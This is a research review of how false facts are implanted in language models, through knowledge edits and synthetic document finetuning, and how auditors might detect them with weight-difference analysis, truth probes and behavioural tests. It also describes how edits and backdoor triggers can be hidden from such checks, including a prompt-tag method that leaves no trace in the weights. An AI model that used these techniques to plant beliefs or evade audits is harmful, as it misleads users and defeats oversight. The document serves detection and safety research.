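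Patil and colleagues had already found traces of deleted answers in a model's middle layers, but their attack required the exact prompt, which KSTER supplies. The old fact can also survive in the edited model, as Holmov and colleagues had shown with a mask they trained. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98 to 38 per cent.

An auditor and a thief need the same list of candidates, but the thief's task is often easier because he may want only people's phone numbers or addresses, which he can look for with a few prompts, while the auditor has to allow for any kind of fact. Sun and colleagues also show that an editor can obscure the fingerprint an edit leaves in the weights, though doing so somewhat reduces the model's general abilities.

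### Is the difference an edit or ordinary fine-tuning?

KSTER assumes that only knowledge editing changed the weights. An examiner comparing two published versions of a model first has to check this. No published study seems to have tested how reliably weight differences distinguish locate-and-edit changes from ordinary fine-tuning, but measurements of both suggest that the clearest cases should be easy to tell apart.

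With both versions, the examiner can see exactly which matrices changed, and fine-tuning usually changes far more of them than an edit does. Full fine-tuning also changes each matrix in far more directions. Altaf compared thirteen pairs of published models with up to 8 billion parameters and found that 91 to 99 per cent of the update's singular values were at least 1 per cent as large as the largest. Fine-tuning does have a few strong directions, but they account for a much smaller share of the change than an edit's do. In one model trained to follow instructions, the strongest direction held an average of 4.2 per cent of the update's squared length, compared with all of it in a single ROME edit.

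But a low-rank change isn't proof of an edit, because LoRA changes also have a low rank. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of LoRA changes of rank one, the same rank as a ROME edit. These changes affected every linear layer except the embeddings, so the number of altered matrices would have distinguished them from a ROME edit. But a developer can also apply LoRA to a single matrix.

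Fine-tuning on a single fact is harder to distinguish from editing. *Behemoth* (2026) fine-tuned a small model this way and measured the effective rank of the weight change, which is roughly the number of directions it mainly uses. It was below 40, out of a possible 256. Training fewer layers reduced it further, in some cases by a factor of ten, so the change might look like a handful of edits.

The direction of the rows might not distinguish an edit from fine-tuning either. In plain gradient descent, each training token adds a multiple of its own key to the rows of the update, so fine-tuning on sentences about the Eiffel Tower would also leave the tower's key in ΔW. C could help tell the two apart, because the rows match the keys only after multiplication by C if the change came from ROME or MEMIT, but match without it if the change came from plain gradient descent. The optimisers that developers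 normally use would blur this difference, and nobody seems to have tried the comparison.

The hardest case is a model that has been both edited and fine-tuned. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that edits cause small, local changes in a model's activations, which the broader changes from later fine-tuning can overwrite. In the weights, the edit would be one direction among the thousands that fine-tuning uses, so the rank of the weight change would no longer show how many facts had been edited. The edit might not be the strongest direction either. In a model with a hidden trigger phrase, *Watch the Weights* (2025) found that the twelfth-largest direction of one matrix's change was enough on its own to separate prompts with the trigger from those without it.

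To pick out an unusual direction, the examiner needs to know what fine-tuning normally does to the same base model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning changed a model's response to each token in its vocabulary. The token rankings from two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes correlated at 0.78, so most of what the measurement picked up came from the base model. Khilar found hidden triggers only after comparing each token's score with its scores in several harmless fine-tunes. Searching a fine-tuned model for one edited subject would probably require the same kind of comparison, with candidate subjects in place of tokens.

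## Are falsehoods taught through documents harder to detect?

Falsehoods taught through documents are harder to detect in most of the ways researchers have tested. A model that has learned a false claim from thousands of generated documents usually applies it in related tasks, repeats it in other languages and keeps asserting it when challenged. Follow-up questions that expose many ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits would therefore miss most of these claims, and ordinary truth probes also classify them as true. But document training leaves traces of its own, and claims that contradict basic knowledge are still fairly easy to expose.

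### Twenty-four false claims

Synthetic document finetuning implants a claim by training the model on many generated documents that treat it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with AlphaEdit and with stating the claim in the prompt. They hope to use implanted beliefs in AI safety research, so they count it as a success when challenging the model doesn't make it abandon one. The same result is a problem for anyone trying to detect planted falsehoods.

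The experiments used 24 claims at four levels of plausibility, usually implanted one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Two of the levels depend on the model's knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends.

| Grade | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
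| Event before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters approved an amendment removing abortion rights in August 2022 |
| Event after the cutoff | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

Each claim came with several paragraphs describing a world where it was true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences. This partly solves a problem with bare triples, which don't specify what else should change.

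For the prompting method, Slocum and colleagues had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts (standing instructions placed before the conversation) for each claim, and kept the most convincing one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence claims and had a language model rewrite each as a subject with an old and a new object.

Document finetuning took far more work. A language model planned, wrote and revised 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbooks, each about 500 tokens long. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained the model on them with LoRA. The documents cost about $80 per claim, or $16 with a cheaper model. Most claims began to take effect at roughly 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

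### Using the claim without being asked about it

Three of the tests checked whether a model would apply a claim that the question didn't mention. For the false claim that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, one test was to write code for a smart oven. Another was about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would matter. The third required a rough estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one, and Slocum and colleagues left out answers that fitted both.

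The prompted and document-trained models usually followed the false claim in these tests, though less often when the claim was egregious. The AlphaEdit models mostly didn't follow it. The paper plots these results without giving the values, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences.

One false claim was that Elena Marconi, an invented researcher, had discovered that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow Fibonacci ratios. When a user asked which of two options a finance degree should require, the document-trained model recommended neuroscience and cited Marconi's work. The AlphaEdit model weighed both options without mentioning her or the discovery. When asked to repair a trading algorithm, the AlphaEdit model did suggest Fibonacci price levels, but real traders use these too, so an unedited model might have done the same.

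AlphaEdit's failure here resembles the poor results of locate-and-edit methods on ripple effects. Another experiment suggests that such failures come from teaching a fact too narrowly, not from editing itself. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training texts at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. With a single prompt, which produced only paraphrases of the description, models did about as well on direct questions as with thousands of prompts, but much worse on related tasks and estimates. A claim taught by finetuning can therefore leave the same contradictions as an edit if the training texts are too similar.

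The diverse documents may also have contained some of the answers. The descriptions they were based on included consequences of the claim, and among 40,000 documents about hot ovens, some probably discussed bakery safety or equipment. The model might then have recalled a consequence instead of inferring it. A tester would see consistent answers either way.

Asking in another language didn't help detect the falsehoods either. Slocum and colleagues translated open questions about the claims into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. The models had been trained on generated documents written only in English, but they gave the false version about as often in these languages as in English. By contrast, in Verma and colleagues' tests on Llama, AlphaEdit edits made in English barely carried over to Hindi, Urdu or Chinese.

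### Challenges and debate

Slocum and colleagues also pressured the models in three ways. They told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. And they had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The warning lowered the document-trained models' belief only slightly, while prompted models often went back to the truth. In the Kansas example, the document-trained model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52 to 48 per cent. The AlphaEdit model replied that it wasn't bound by any finetuning and correctly reported that the amendment had failed. Xie and colleagues similarly found that suitable prompts make edited models return to their old answers. But the published Kansas example doesn't show the AlphaEdit model's answer without the warning,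 so the edit may never have worked.

Asking a model to find errors was a better test of implausible claims. The model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. For most other claims, the document-trained models failed to find the falsehood. The Kansas model disputed a minor point about whether courts were still blocking an abortion ban, then repeated the false claim that the amendment had passed.

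Document-trained models also held on to most claims in the debates, while prompted models often gave them up. However, in the published Kansas debate, the opponent only questions whether such a narrow victory could have had legal effects so quickly, and never states that voters rejected the amendment. The document-trained models gave up the false claim much more often when they received a detailed true account presented as a web search result. An examiner can't treat such a reversal as a sign of tampering, because false search results swayed the unedited model about as strongly.

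Letting the model reason for longer made little difference. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six of the claims. They had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering and told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge. It changed its position while reasoning in at most about 10 per cent of cases, and for the more plausible claims, these changes were usually from the truth to the falsehood. In one answer it acknowledged the common advice to bake cakes at 350°F but still chose 450°F.

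### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit was at a disadvantage in these tests because its developers designed it for facts with a short subject and a short object, whereas the Kansas claim involves a vote, a margin, a campaign and a court case. Slocum and colleagues describe how hard it is to convert such a story into edits. In a sentence like "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", it isn't clear which amendment passed. Adding the missing details before the subject changes the key vector, so the edit attaches to the long phrase and may not work when a question is worded differently.

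They tried to compensate by making more edits per claim, but found no consistent improvement across 2, 20 and 100 differently worded edits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Finetuning the same model on documents worked far better.

Their description of AlphaEdit also differs from the published method. They describe changing the first matrix of a feed-forward network in a single layer, whereas AlphaEdit normally changes the second matrix in several layers. This may only be a mistake in the write-up, but if they ran it that way, it could explain some of the poor results.

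A fairer test would teach the same simple fact, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Rome, once through AlphaEdit and once through documents. Slocum and colleagues didn't do this. Their results show that AlphaEdit is a poor way to implant a story, but not that models abandon every edited fact when challenged. The ripple-effect and true-or-false tests, which used simple facts, do give some support to that broader claim.

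### What an ordinary truth probe reads

The classifiers that Youssef and colleagues trained look for signs that someone edited a fact. A truth probe instead looks for signs that the model treats a statement as true. It is a linear probe, trained on hidden states from statements known to be true or false, and it calculates

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the hidden state at the statement's last token, and training sets the weights w and the constant b.

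Slocum and colleagues trained their probes on layer 35 of the 70-billion-parameter model. The 200 training statements were unrelated to the implanted claims and came from multiple-choice questions about what kind of thing something is, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or an artist. The researchers then applied the probes to two answers to each question about an implanted claim, one false and one true. They counted the implant as successful only if the probe labelled the false answer true and the true answer false. Labelling each answer true or false at random with equal probability would produce this result in 25 per cent of cases.

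With both prompting and document finetuning, the probes classified most planted falsehoods as true and their true versions as false, except for the most egregious claims. Scanning a document-trained model's answers with such a probe would therefore miss most planted falsehoods and might flag the true versions instead.

The paper gives no probe result for AlphaEdit, although the chart's legend includes it. It is therefore still unknown whether a truth probe would classify a ROME or AlphaEdit falsehood as true. It also seems that no published study has run Youssef and colleagues' edit classifier on claims taught through documents. That classifier relies heavily on unusually high next-token probabilities, and Slocum and colleagues didn't compare the model's next-token probabilities for taught claims with its confidence in ordinary facts.

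When Slocum and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice answers with ordinary chat answers, the probes often made the same double error on the original model, which had learned none of the claims. A high error rate can therefore mean that the probe works badly on that kind of text, so an examiner would first have to test the probe on the original model.

### Stricter probes

A probe trained on ordinary facts could miss a difference that a more specialised one would find, so Slocum and colleagues trained a specialised probe. They first used document finetuning to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they hadn't implanted, for a total of 60. They trained the probe on true and false statements from 59 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. They call this adversarial probing. The true implanted claims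 served as a control, because a probe that detected only recent training would have labelled them false too.

These probes labelled most of the false claims as false, but missed every claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. The experiment shows that a direction learned from the other 59 topics doesn't work on the missed claims. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe can't tell these claims from real knowledge, but some other direction might.

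The result for events after the cutoff is also less surprising than it sounds. A truth probe can only detect what the model has learned, and the model had never learned what really happened, so nothing in it contradicted the false version. The original model already tended to favour the false versions of these events, because the real ones were surprising. One supposedly false claim in the published list, about the attacks on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025, describes them much as they happened, which is probably a mistake in the list. The three missed claims about earlier events are stronger evidence, because they contradict information in the model's original training data.

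Removing the true implanted claims from the training set made the probe's task easier, because the probe could then also use signs of recent training on generated text. It detected more of the claims about events before the cutoff, but still missed all of the claims about later events.

The model doesn't necessarily disbelieve a claim that the probe can pick out. Slocum and colleagues examined one probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks hidden states into features that people can often interpret. Some of the probe's most important features responded to conspiracy theories and false statements about geography. Others responded to hypothetical scenarios, or to whether something was normal or unusual. The generated documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

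A bigger problem with using the stricter probe in practice is that its training set included known false claims implanted in the same model. An examiner with a suspect model wouldn't have such examples. They could implant some false claims themselves, but nobody has shown that a probe trained on those would detect claims implanted by someone else.

### Traces left by the documents

Training on thousands of documents about one topic makes a model bring up that topic too often. Slocum and colleagues implanted the claim that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then cited the drug when asked how American regulators assess treatments for rare neurological diseases. Such mentions were much more common when they trained on the generated documents alone. Adding ordinary web text reduced them, as did starting each document with a special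 tag, which taught the model to raise the topic mainly after that tag. Even with both measures, the models mentioned the implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

This habit lets an examiner search for implanted claims without a list of facts to check. Asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often brought out the implanted claim. So did a four-turn conversation with a second language model that was told only that the first had recently been trained on something. The models named the topic about as often when told that the new information was true as when told that it was false, so their answers reflected what training had emphasised rather than any recognition of a falsehood. Someone planting a claim could make the question about surprising beliefs less effective by keeping words of surprise out of the documents.

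An examiner who has a copy of the original model can compare its hidden states with those of the trained model. Slocum and colleagues ran 2,000 ordinary web texts through Qwen3-1.7B before and after training, averaged the change in hidden states at one layer, and converted that average into likely words. Many of the top 20 words concerned the implanted claim, although the texts didn't. This worked on models trained without the tag, but mixing more web text into the training data weakened the signal. A ROME edit should leave hardly any such trace when the texts don't mention its subject.

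The rank of the weight change wouldn't reliably distinguish this training from an edit. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank-64 LoRA changes, but a rank-one change to each adapted matrix also implanted claims well when they trained for ten passes through the documents instead of one.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, report another side effect. They trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B on 10,000 documents each, with one false claim per copy. Each model then had to complete a sentence saying whether something was real or fictional. The score was the average probability of "real" for 24 real things minus the average for 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts, so a perfect model would score 1. The document-trained models lost much of the original model's ability to tell the two apart, but their results on three standard tests of knowledge and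 reasoning hardly changed. An examiner could run this check without knowing the planted claim's subject. Sutradhar and Roger don't mention mixing ordinary web text into the training of these models, which might reduce the damage.

### Belief or role-play?

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) praises Slocum and colleagues' work as a case study but argues that document finetuning doesn't establish what a model believes. Researchers still have to investigate that as they would for any other model. Even consistent false answers might come from role-play, and answers may also depend on the context. The gravity example shows why context matters, since the model used a law and also identified it as false.

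Slocum and colleagues found some evidence that the document-trained model isn't just role-playing. They told an unedited model to pretend that a claim was true, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model dropped subtle claims and claims about events before the cutoff much more often than the document-trained model did. In another experiment, they added a notice to every training document saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. The models still learned all but the egregious claims. The claims failed to carry over to normal conversation only when the training consisted of chats in which the model was told to pretend.

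Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens, to count how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in a model's middle layers. In the original model, many such words appeared for false claims. In a model trained on documents asserting a false claim, few appeared for that claim, but they still appeared for other false claims. The training had therefore changed how the model handled that one claim without making it accept falsehoods in general.

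They also developed a method that could make a model repeat a particular falsehood without leaving a trace of it in the weights. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, putting the relevant claim in a tagged part of the prompt before each document. When they then put a new claim in the tag, the model often treated it as its own knowledge. On simple questions about new claims, 86 per cent of its answers followed the claim without naming the prompt as the source, compared with 9 per cent of the original model's answers. Comparing the two models' weights would show extensive training but not the new claim, which exists only in the prompt. Users of a chat product can't normally see that part of the prompt, but pushing back on the claim would work better than it does with a model trained on documents about that claim.
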